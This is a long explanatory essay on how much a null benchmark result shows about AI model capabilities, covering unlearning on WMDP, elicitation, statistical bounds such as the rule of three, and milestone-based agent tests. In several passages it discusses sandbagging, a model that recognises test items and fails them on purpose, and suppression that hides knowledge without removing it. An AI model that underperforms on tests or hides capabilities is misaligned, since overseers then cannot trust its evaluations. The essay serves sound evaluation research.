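# What a null result on a fixed benchmark can establish about model capabilities

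## What counts as a null result, and what is it a result about?

Researchers usually test what an AI model can do with a fixed benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule that they choose before testing the model. A null result is an outcome that shows no sign of what they were testing for, such as when the model solves none of the tasks or scores no better than blind guessing. Null results matter in AI safety, where a developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it failed every test of some dangerous skill.

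WMDP, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Researchers use WMDP to check whether unlearning (training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities) has worked. When a model scores 25%, the literature often concludes that it doesn't know the subject. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) takes low scores to suggest that the model has forgotten the harmful information, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes the accuracy as reflecting whether the model has "truly forgotten" it.

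Now compare a result from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026). The method brought Zephyr-7B, a small language model, from 43.10% down to 26.47% on the cybersecurity questions, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, barely moved (58.90% to 58.05%). But the method leaves the model's weights, the learned numbers that store whatever the model knows, as they were. It only redirects the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes as it runs. Switch the redirection off and you have the model that scored 43.10% again. So the score fell almost to chance, and no knowledge went anywhere. (The paper itself says that WMDP probes "capability suppression", which is a fair name for what happened.)

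### Four forms of null result

What "finding nothing" amounts to depends on the test. There are four common forms:

- Zero successes: a model attempts a mathematics problem 128 times and never solves it.
- A chance-level score: a model answers four-option questions and gets a quarter of them right.
- No significant difference: novices with an AI assistant do a laboratory task no better, within statistical error, than novices without one.
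- No match: researchers compare a network's internal units with a label set (a finite list of named concepts, also called a concept library), and no unit matches the concept they care about.

A comparison between groups of novices tests people using a model, so a failure can be due to the person. With a label set, researchers fix a vocabulary in advance instead of a list of questions, so a concept they left out cannot appear in the results.

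### Four claims that a null result may have to support

People use the same 25% to support quite different claims. In rising order of strength:

1. The model failed these items in this setup.
2. Its success rate on items of this kind is below some value.
3. Nobody with a stated budget could get it to succeed.
4. The knowledge is not in the model.

A null result establishes that the model failed these items in this setup, provided that someone recorded the setup. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for describing it: the evaluated subject (which model and version, and whether it was fine-tuned), its operational context (settings, tools, and limits on queries or tokens), the task mode (picking from options or writing a free answer), and the metric. In the Zephyr case, the evaluated subject is Zephyr with its activations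 redirected, and stating this resolves much of the puzzle. Evaluators often omit such details. NIST, the American standards agency, complains that many of today's evaluations leave unclear what the evaluators measured.

A claim about a success rate extends beyond the questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the news site Executive Gov summarises them, the first is performance on the fixed set of questions, and the second is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Inferring the second from the first takes statistics and some reason to think that the questions represent the population. The WMDP researchers offered such a reason. They had held back 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish,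 and two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. That supports treating the public set as a stand-in for the private one, but it doesn't settle how well either set represents everything a weapon-maker would need.

The claim about a budget concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) ties the amount of work needed to the adversary. Modest effort may be enough when the worry is an unskilled attacker, while a sophisticated one calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, with tools, agent software and fine-tuning on relevant data. So a claim of this sort has to name the budget. Without one, "Nobody could get it to succeed" claims, or comes close to claiming, that the knowledge is not in the model.

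Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do but not upper bounds, however thorough the evaluators are, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities in one benchmark and then, with better software around the same model, 71% on a single attempt.

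Their position is less sweeping than it sounds, though, when compared with the four claims. They accept that a score on a test set predicts performance on further questions from the same set, which is a claim about a rate. They also accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse by outdoing the attackers they worry about, which is a claim about a budget, although they doubt that anyone does this at present. But they reject the last step, from "we couldn't get it to do this" to "it can't". They think this step matters most for AI systems acting on their own, since such a system might use abilities that no evaluator found.

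### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists would describe the gap between Zephyr's 26% and what its weights contain as one between performance and competence. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who passes a test by cheating without knowing the material, and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It argues that people who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to debunk successes and seldom to question failures.

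When a language model has an ability but fails to show it on a test, the cause is often something mundane, like formatting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model (one without the later training that makes models follow instructions) on a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can keep track of what somebody wrongly believes. The model may be unable to answer in the required format and still assign a higher probability to the right completion. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) had already suggested treating the probabilities a model gives to strings of text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. That makes competence measurable, at least for some linguistic knowledge. Whether this notion of competence is the one that matters for safety depends on who has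 access, since someone who holds the weights can read those probabilities, while a customer using a chat window usually can't.

If any failure can be blamed on performance, no failure can ever be evidence that a capability is absent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes a sensible limit, which is to excuse a failure only when there is a better explanation than the absence of the capability. Trouble with the letters in "strawberry" meets this test. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and a model that receives "str", "aw" and "berry" has no direct access to the letters, so its failure has more to do with how it receives the text than with how it reasons. If a model fails a chemistry question in every format anyone tries, and no better explanation is available, the failure counts as evidence that it lacks the capability.

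### "It would succeed if it tried"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, turned the distinction into a definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they mean less by the word than it suggests. A model "tries" to add two numbers when adding is the best explanation of its output. Their behavioural check for this is that the output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to addition, and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but it will still answer 57 if the 23 is changed to 24, so it wasn't adding.

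Under this definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling settings, tools and so on) in which it reliably succeeds on the relevant questions whenever it tries. To apply the definition, the evaluator picks several sets of conditions, runs many questions under each, discards the outputs where the model wasn't trying, and measures the success rate among the rest.

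This has two consequences for null results. First, if the correct options are evenly spread, a model that answers "A" to every WMDP question scores 25%, the same as a model that reads each question carefully but doesn't know the answers. Because the first model's answer never changes with the question, the evaluator has to discard all its outputs, and its score is then no evidence about the capability in either direction. Second, one example can prove a claim that begins "There exists some set of conditions", but refuting it requires checking every set. Harding and Sharadin's procedure covers several sets of conditions, not all of them, so a conclusion of "not able" rests on a guess that the untried ones would have given the same result.

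Harding and Sharadin also point out a weak spot in their account. Suppose training stopped a model from ever trying to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin think an amendment from the philosophy of action can handle this case, but the case is uncomfortably close to what unlearning researchers hope to achieve.

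### A score needs a theory behind it

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, push the question back a step. To treat a score as evidence of capability at all, they argue, is already to assume some theory of what being capable means, and evaluators rarely state theirs. The usual unstated theory comes from early twentieth-century psychometrics, where an observed score is a true score plus random error:

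$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\epsilon] = 0$$

Jo and Wilson object that language models also make systematic errors, because phrasing, sampling settings and context each push the score in some direction. Asking more questions averages out random errors but not these. A thousand questions in a format the model can't handle would give a very precise but wrong estimate of its capability.

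Another theory on their list, from cognitive diagnosis, is handier for thinking about failures. Each question has a slip probability $s$, the chance that a test-taker who has the required skills gets it wrong anyway, and a guess probability $g$, the chance that one who lacks them gets it right. A wrong answer then has probability $s$ if the skills are there and $1-g$ if they aren't. On a four-option question $g$ is about 0.25, so $1-g$ is 0.75. If the format is bad enough to push $s$ up to 0.75 as well, skilled and unskilled models fail equally often and a wrong answer carries no information at all. (The ratio of the two probabilities is a likelihood ratio, and here it equals 1.)

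The choice of theory can also change which ability we blame for a poor result. Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on several tasks and fitted different theories to the same answers. Under one theory, poor results on a movie-recommendation task could only be explained by lower estimates of the models' social reasoning. A second theory included world knowledge as a separate skill. Under that theory, weak world knowledge explained more of the failure, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

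Disagreements like this occur in ordinary research. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as beyond a model when 128 attempts yield no success, which puts the success rate below about 3/128, or 0.023, with 95% confidence. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the success rate exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.001. A model with a true success rate of 0.005 is well below the first paper's bound, but it counts as capable under the second paper's definition if the threshold is 0.001. Neither paper is mistaken. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-0.005)^{1000}$, about 99%, so whether the model is capable depends on whether anyone would make a thousand attempts and could recognise the one that worked.

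### Two imaginary models

It is too simple to treat successes as solid evidence and failures as weak evidence. Barnett and Thiergart come close to doing this when they write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability. Two deliberately unrealistic models show the problem.

One system is a look-up table that holds only the right answer to every question on the benchmark. It gets a perfect score but can't answer any other question. The other system has the full capability, but it checks whether each input belongs to the benchmark and, if so, passes it to a component that returns a wrong answer. It therefore scores zero, although it performs well everywhere else.

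Anyone who sees only inputs and outputs on the benchmark will misjudge both models, so interpreting a pass or a fail requires an assumption from outside the data. For a pass, the assumption is that success carries over to questions the model hasn't seen, which evaluators can check reasonably well by writing new ones. (For hazardous knowledge, even the table is somewhat worrying, since it would give its stored answers to anyone who asked.) For a fail, the assumption is that the model behaves under test as it does elsewhere. New questions expose a model that recognises particular items, but not one that recognises tests in general, because the new questions also look like a test.

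### What a null result has to assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them. Where a developer can't, they say, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond the specific tests, which leaves only the claim that it failed these items in this setup. For anything stronger, a null result needs some or all of the following:

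- Enough trials. A handful of failures is compatible with a success rate that would worry anyone.
- Coverage. The items or labels have to represent the whole body of knowledge or behaviour that the claim is about. Where the items are stand-ins for a more dangerous task, success on them must be necessary for success on the real thing, or a model could fail the stand-in and manage the real task by another route.
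- A test that registers success. If a capable model would usually fail too, because of the format, the scoring or a broken tool, its failure means little.
- Sufficient elicitation, measured against a named adversary and budget. The claim that the knowledge is not in the model asks for much more, since it has to hold for methods that nobody has tried yet.
- A model that isn't holding back. Deliberate underperformance on a test, or sandbagging, is the realistic relative of the imaginary model that fails only when tested, and a model that sandbags well enough can defeat a test that meets every other condition.

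## How much do zero successes in n trials rule out?

Suppose a model fails all $n$ trials, which are independent random draws from the tasks that the claim is about. Suppose also that every other assumption behind the null result holds, except perhaps that $n$ is large enough. How high could the model's success rate $p$ still be?

### The rule of three

A model with success rate $p$ fails one trial with probability $1-p$, and fails $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, evaluators rule out any rate at which a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is the rate exactly on that line:

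$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives an approximation that needs no calculator. The left side becomes $n\ln(1-p)$, which is close to $-np$ when $p$ is small, and the right side becomes $\ln 0.05$, which is about $-3$. So $p \approx 3/n$.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The rule slightly overstates the bound for small samples (15% against an exact 14% at $n=20$), but the difference hardly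 matters above about 30 trials.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 prompts that ask a model for harmful output, so a "success" here is a harmful answer. If a model produces none, the exact bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/520}$, or 0.574%, and the rule of three gives 0.577%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, restates the bound as roughly one in 174. Zero harmful answers on AdvBench is therefore compatible with more than 5,000 per million requests of the same kind.

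The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were 0.574% or higher, the evaluator would see zero successes at most one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 0.574%, because that probability would also depend on what we believed about the model beforehand.

### A bound is not an estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, examined how much those earlier beliefs matter. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it on the result. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, leads to a bound of about $3/(n+1)$, practically the same as the rule of three. But it puts half its weight on rates above 50%, and few people believe that about a rare event. Other priors meant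 to express ignorance give very different bounds when there are no successes. With ten trials, the rate that has 95% of the probability below it ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior.

The main example in Winkler and colleagues' paper is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans readable. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000. Doctors give a new one to 167 patients and nobody reacts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, although nothing in the data suggests that the new agent is worse. When Winkler and colleagues started from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% bound was 0.11% and the average estimate was 0.022%. For a language model, the previous version's measured rate could take the place of the old agent's risk, but it's harder to justify as a starting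 point because new models are usually more capable than old ones.

A high bound can even be the less cautious choice, because overstating a test's false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder is 1.8% if you use the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% if you use the best estimate, about 1 in 14,000.

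Evaluators can make a similar mistake when they compare models. Suppose an old model fails all of 100 trials and a new one fails all of 1,000. The upper bounds on their success rates are about 3% and 0.3%, but they differ only because the new model had more trials, so they don't show that it is ten times safer. Eypasch and colleagues warned surgeons that the higher bound from a small series doesn't mean its true complication rate is higher.

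### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

A null result is evidence that a model lacks a capability, provided that a success was more likely if the model had it. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a short proof. Your probability before the test that the model has the capability is a weighted average of what it would be after a success and what it would be after a failure, so if a success would raise it, a failure must lower it. People often answer a null result with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is true only in the sense that failing to find something doesn't prove that it isn't there.

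Bayes's rule says by how much. Writing the belief as odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{capable} \mid \text{null})}{P(\text{not capable} \mid \text{null})} = \frac{P(\text{capable})}{P(\text{not capable})} \times \frac{P(\text{null} \mid \text{capable})}{P(\text{null} \mid \text{not capable})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A null result is evidence of absence exactly when this ratio is below 1, meaning the null result is less probable if the capability is present than if it is absent. If the ratio is 0.99, the null result is evidence of absence, but too weak to matter much. Much of the disagreement over the slogan is about whether "evidence" means any change in the odds or only a change large enough to mention.

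Yudkowsky criticizes Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, for telling a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was ominous because it suggested they were waiting for the right moment. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can reason the same way. Suppose the evaluator gives a 50% chance that the model can't do the task, 40% that it can and would certainly show it, and 10% that it can but would hide it. If the model then fails every trial, the second possibility is eliminated and the other two keep their 5-to-1 ratio, so the evaluator should now give 83% to inability and 17% to hiding. The evaluator is right that hiding has become more likely, but the probability that the model has the capability has fallen from 50% to 17%.

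*Evidence of absence* (Stanley, 2026) describes 100 bags of 100 balls, all white except for one black ball in one of the bags. If you pick a bag at random, the chance that it holds the black ball is 1%. After you draw 99 white balls from it without putting any back, the chance is about 0.01%. It drops this far because you have nearly emptied the bag. Prompting a model is more like putting each ball back before drawing again. The bag with the black ball would then give 99 white draws in a row 37% of the time ($0.99^{99}$), so the chance that you picked that bag falls only from 1% to about 0.37%.

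In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that probability alone doesn't account for how geologists who study the deep past use missing evidence, since they use it productively even where they had little hope of finding any evidence. Brewer explains that these appeals to missing evidence give researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. This seems right about what to do after a null result, such as checking whether the test could have worked, but it doesn't replace the likelihood ratio as a measure of how much the result itself should change anyone's beliefs.

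### What 520 failures do to a belief

To compute a likelihood ratio, you have to say what rate "capable" means and what rate you are comparing it with. Call the higher rate $p_1$ and the lower one $p_0$. A clean record of $n$ trials then has the ratio

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}$$

The table works this out for 520 clean trials, for someone who began by giving the two rates equal odds.

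| Higher rate | Compared with | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.59 | 37% |

Zero successes in 520 trials is strong evidence against a 1% success rate, whichever comparison you choose. A model with that rate would average about five successes, so getting none would be surprising. The same result barely changes the odds of a 0.1% rate, because the average would then be about half a success and zero would be the most likely outcome.

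The likelihood ratio also depends on which rates are compared. For the same record, the ratio for a 0.1% rate is 0.77 against 0.05% but 0.59 against exactly zero. Kaur compares each rate with half of itself because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. That is sensible if the claim is that a new model does harm half as often as the last one. If the claim is that the model lacks the ability, the natural comparison is zero, or something very close to it, and Kaur's numbers make the clean record look like weaker evidence than it is. Readers can learn little from a likelihood ratio if the evaluator doesn't report the two rates behind it.

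### Rates that no affordable test can reach

Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author at a company's research group, APIsec Research Labs, but anyone can check its arithmetic by hand. (Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, and the harm rates in it are assumptions, not measurements.) Its most useful result comes from running the likelihood-ratio formula backwards. Decide how small a ratio $\tau$ you need before you will call the evidence informative, and how many trials $N$ anyone could afford. Write $r$ for the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one. Then the lowest rate that a clean record can say anything useful about is roughly

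$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

Suppose a benchmark can have at most 100,000 trials, and we want zero successes to at least halve the odds of a given success rate against a rate half as large. This is possible only if the given rate is at least about $1.4\times10^{-5}$, or one success in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

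The boundary exists, but its position depends partly on which rates you compare and how far you want the odds to fall. If you compare with zero instead of half the rate, it drops to $7\times10^{-6}$, and if you want the odds to fall a hundredfold, it rises to $9\times10^{-5}$. Kaur doesn't claim that chemical, biological or nuclear misuse falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates. The rate also depends on the test as well as the model, so a stricter scoring rule or more skilled prompting can raise a harm's rate from below the boundary to above it.

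For less extreme rates, Kaur tabulates how many clean trials it takes to support various claims, again comparing each rate with half of itself:

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds on the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
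| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row about passing less than 5% of the time uses the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by the rate to be excluded to get the number of items needed. Every other row also depends on a comparison rate. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every claim in the 1% column, only the weakest in the 0.1% column, and none in the columns to the right. A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.1% would get through all of AdvBench without giving one 59% of the time.

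Kaur ties the required change in the odds to what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe model would be $L$ times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe are $O$ before the test, then releasing it makes sense once the likelihood ratio is at or below $1/(L \times O)$. For a regulator with $L = 100$ and even odds, the ratio has to reach 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials at a 1% rate and 92,097 at 0.01%. The prior odds affect the decision even when nobody states them. If the same regulator had started at odds of 1 to 100, the formula would give a ratio of 1, and no evidence from the test would be needed.

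Comparing two models' success rates takes many more trials than putting an upper bound on one, because both measurements are uncertain. Kaur calculates that you would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Does a clean record outweigh a single failure?

Kaur shows that whether one harmful answer counts for more than a run of refusals depends on the rate in question, though many people feel that it outweighs any number of them. Kaur compares each rate with half that rate over 520 trials. At a rate of about 0.13%, a clean record and a record with exactly one harmful answer carry equal weight. Above that rate the clean record carries more weight, 1.4 times as much at a rate of 1%.

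This result favours clean records less than it seems to. At a rate of 1% you expect about five harmful answers in 520, and at 0.5% about two or three, so seeing only one is evidence for the *lower* rate. At 1%, Kaur is therefore comparing strong evidence that the model is safer with slightly weaker evidence of the same thing. As Kaur acknowledges, a single harmful answer starts to count in the model's favour at about 0.27%. So the range in which a clean record outweighs a failure that counts against the model is only 0.13% to 0.27%.

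One genuine success refutes the claim that a model can't do something at all (a success rate of zero), no matter how many times it fails. The only question is whether the success was genuine. If the scoring produces a false success with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of about $1/\varepsilon$ in favour of the capability.

### What counts as one trial

These calculations assume that the $n$ trials are independent, but benchmark questions often aren't. Question writers work from templates, or paraphrase one question ten times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine independent questions would.

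Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. A set of 520 questions, the size of AdvBench, would then count as about 274 independent questions, and the rule of three would give a bound of 1.1% instead of 0.57%. With 25 questions per template, the divisor is 3.4.

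Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide, because the formula describes how clustering increases the variance of an average, which isn't quite the right quantity for a bound from zero successes. The more careful method lets each template have its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 52 templates of ten questions each, with the same correlation of 0.1, this method gives a bound of about 0.82%, so the formula overstates the effect of clustering here. If the correlation were perfect, the 520 questions would count as only 52, and the bound would be 5.6%.

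Repeated sampling raises the same problem. Kaur notes that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate that matters to users.

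Whether repeats help depends on how the successes would be spread across questions. An average rate of 0.5% might mean that the model succeeds on every question once in 200 attempts, or that it always succeeds on one question in 200 and never on the rest. Repeating the same questions would reveal the capability in the first case, but only new questions would in the second. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found something like the second pattern on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where models always solved some tasks and never solved others. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a statistical framework for such data, models repeats within questions, and questions within subject areas, as separate levels, each with its own uncertainty, instead of averaging the results and applying a simple test to the averages.

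With skilled human testers, the number of trials can be miscounted by a much larger factor. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires someone to start over without knowing what happened in the first.

One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose an expert's campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a capable model and 10% of the time (perhaps by false alarm) against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a success to match this, if the capable model's success rate is 0.1% and the acceptable model's is 0.05%. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative. To get real ones, evaluators would have to run the same campaign on a positive control (a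 model known to have the capability) and on a model known to be acceptable.

### Planning the test in advance

A developer can use a standard one-sided test to support a claim that a success rate is below some threshold. The evaluator assumes that the rate is at or above the threshold, and rejects that assumption only if so few successes would be unlikely if it were true. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi), a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, develops exact tests of this kind and applies them to published data. It reports that several widely cited findings of "no dangerous capability" had too few trials for the thresholds that their policy claims implied.

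A test for a low success rate can allow some successes. To show that the rate is below 1% at the usual 5% significance level, you need 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with at most one. The zero-success test needs fewer trials, but a model whose true rate is below 1% is more likely to fail it. If the true rate is 0.1%, the model will succeed at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time.

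If you plan 299 trials and see one success, continuing to 473 in the hope of seeing no more raises the error rate. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% passes this combined procedure 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Sequential tests let evaluators check the data as they go without this inflation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a classic one, the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

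A stopping rule can save trials only compared with tests that fix a larger number in advance to leave room for a few successes. Under any stopping rule, fewer than 299 trials without a success are too few to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would produce such a record more than 5% of the time.

A developer who tests for many dangerous capabilities is more likely to wrongly rule out at least one. If a model is exactly at the threshold on 20 of them, and each test has a 5% error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one test wrongly clears it. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt it, along with a less strict correction called Simes. For 20 capabilities and a 1% threshold, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of trials needed without a success from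 299 to 597 per capability.

The correction is needed when a developer makes several separate claims and somebody might rely on any one of them by itself. A developer who claims only that the model has none of the 20 capabilities, and withdraws that claim if any test finds one, doesn't need it. If the claim is false, the model has at least one of the capabilities, and the test for that capability already has at least a 95% chance of detecting it.

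### Tasks with several milestones

Some of the tasks that worry evaluators most are long, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers or acquiring money. Agents rarely complete them from start to finish, so testing them directly produces almost nothing but failures. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed breaking such a task into milestones, starting the agent at each one in turn, and testing whether it gets past. If the agent would have to pass four milestones in a row, its chance of passing them all is the product of four probabilities, so modest bounds on each can give a tight bound on the whole task.

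Showing directly that a task has at most a 1% chance of success, at 97.5% confidence, takes 368 failed runs. With four milestones and a single pass through them, it takes 12 failed tests, three at each milestone. A reduction this large is a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine what a record of failures at every milestone can establish about an agent that may try many times. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance at each of four milestones and a budget of 100 attempts, where an attempt means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run can start at no more than 97 of the 100 attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most $97 \times 0.05^4$, or 0.06%. If the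 agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere in the 100 attempts, and the chance of finishing is 74%.

For $k$ milestones with success rates $p_1,\dots,p_k$ and a budget of $B$ attempts, the two bounds are

$$P(\text{complete}) \le (B-k+1)\prod_i p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{complete}) \le \binom{B}{k}\prod_i p_i$$

with the left one for an agent that loses everything on a failure and the right one for an agent that loses nothing. Checkpoints that save progress only at certain milestones give results in between. The number of failed tests that an evaluator needs also depends on this. To certify at 97.5% confidence that an agent with a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task, it takes about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

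Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided attempts at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". They first find the combinations of success rates that would produce forty straight failures at least 2.5% of the time. Of these, the combination most likely to complete all four milestones in one uninterrupted pass has a success rate of 8.8% at each. If a failure erases all progress, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. The same forty failures can therefore support a reassuring claim or almost none, depending on whether the agent would keep its progress outside the test, which the test results don't show.

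Checkpoints also change which milestones are worth testing. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones. It must pass three of them in a row without a failure, and the fourth comes alone after a checkpoint. With 10,000 attempts, the agent is almost certain to pass the lone milestone but still unlikely to complete the run of three. The evaluator therefore learns almost nothing about the overall risk by testing the lone milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for very small risks, the most efficient plan divides nearly all of the tests equally among the milestones in stretches that the agent is still unlikely to complete.

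All these certificates assume that the success rate evaluators measure from a prepared starting point is at least as high as the agent's rate in deployment, whatever has happened before. Evaluators can't check this assumption with the tests themselves. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple case in which it fails. Suppose a hidden factor is favourable in 10% of campaigns, and the agent passes every milestone when it is favourable and none otherwise. Evaluators who start each test afresh would measure a 10% success rate at each of two milestones and multiply these to get a 1% chance of passing both. The true chance is 10%, because the agent passes both milestones whenever the factor is favourable.

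The hidden factor could be as ordinary as whether the user has found a good way to phrase the task. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from failed attempts, if it can skip a milestone or find another route, or if the prepared starting point is harder to work from than the one the agent would have made. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who report that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the rate at which agents actually complete the whole task. Running some complete attempts alongside the milestone tests could reveal such a gap, but if success is rare enough, those attempts will all fail too, and by the rule of three they will rule out little.

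## Do the questions cover the knowledge that matters?

By the rule of three, 520 failures with no successes give an upper bound of 0.57% on the success rate, but only for requests drawn from the same source as those 520. The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of requests people might send the model, and testing more prompts from the same source won't change that.

Kaur gives a counterexample in which a model gives dangerous help only on a kind of request that the test almost never samples but that makes up almost all real use. For instance, the model might give dangerous help on every request in Swahili and on no others, where Swahili accounts for one test prompt in a million and 99% of real requests. An evaluator who draws 100,000 test prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of dangerous answers. That bound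 is correct for the test distribution, where the true rate is 0.0001%, but the rate in real use is 99%.

Several million prompts would probably reveal the problem in this case. But a test of any size can miss a sufficiently rare kind of prompt, and if the test has no Swahili, no number of prompts is enough. So a perfect null result on the test puts no bound on what the model does in real use unless the evaluator also assumes something about how the distribution of test prompts relates to the distribution of prompts in real use.

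One such assumption is that no kind of request is more than $c$ times as common in real use as in the test. If $h$ is 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] \le c\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$$

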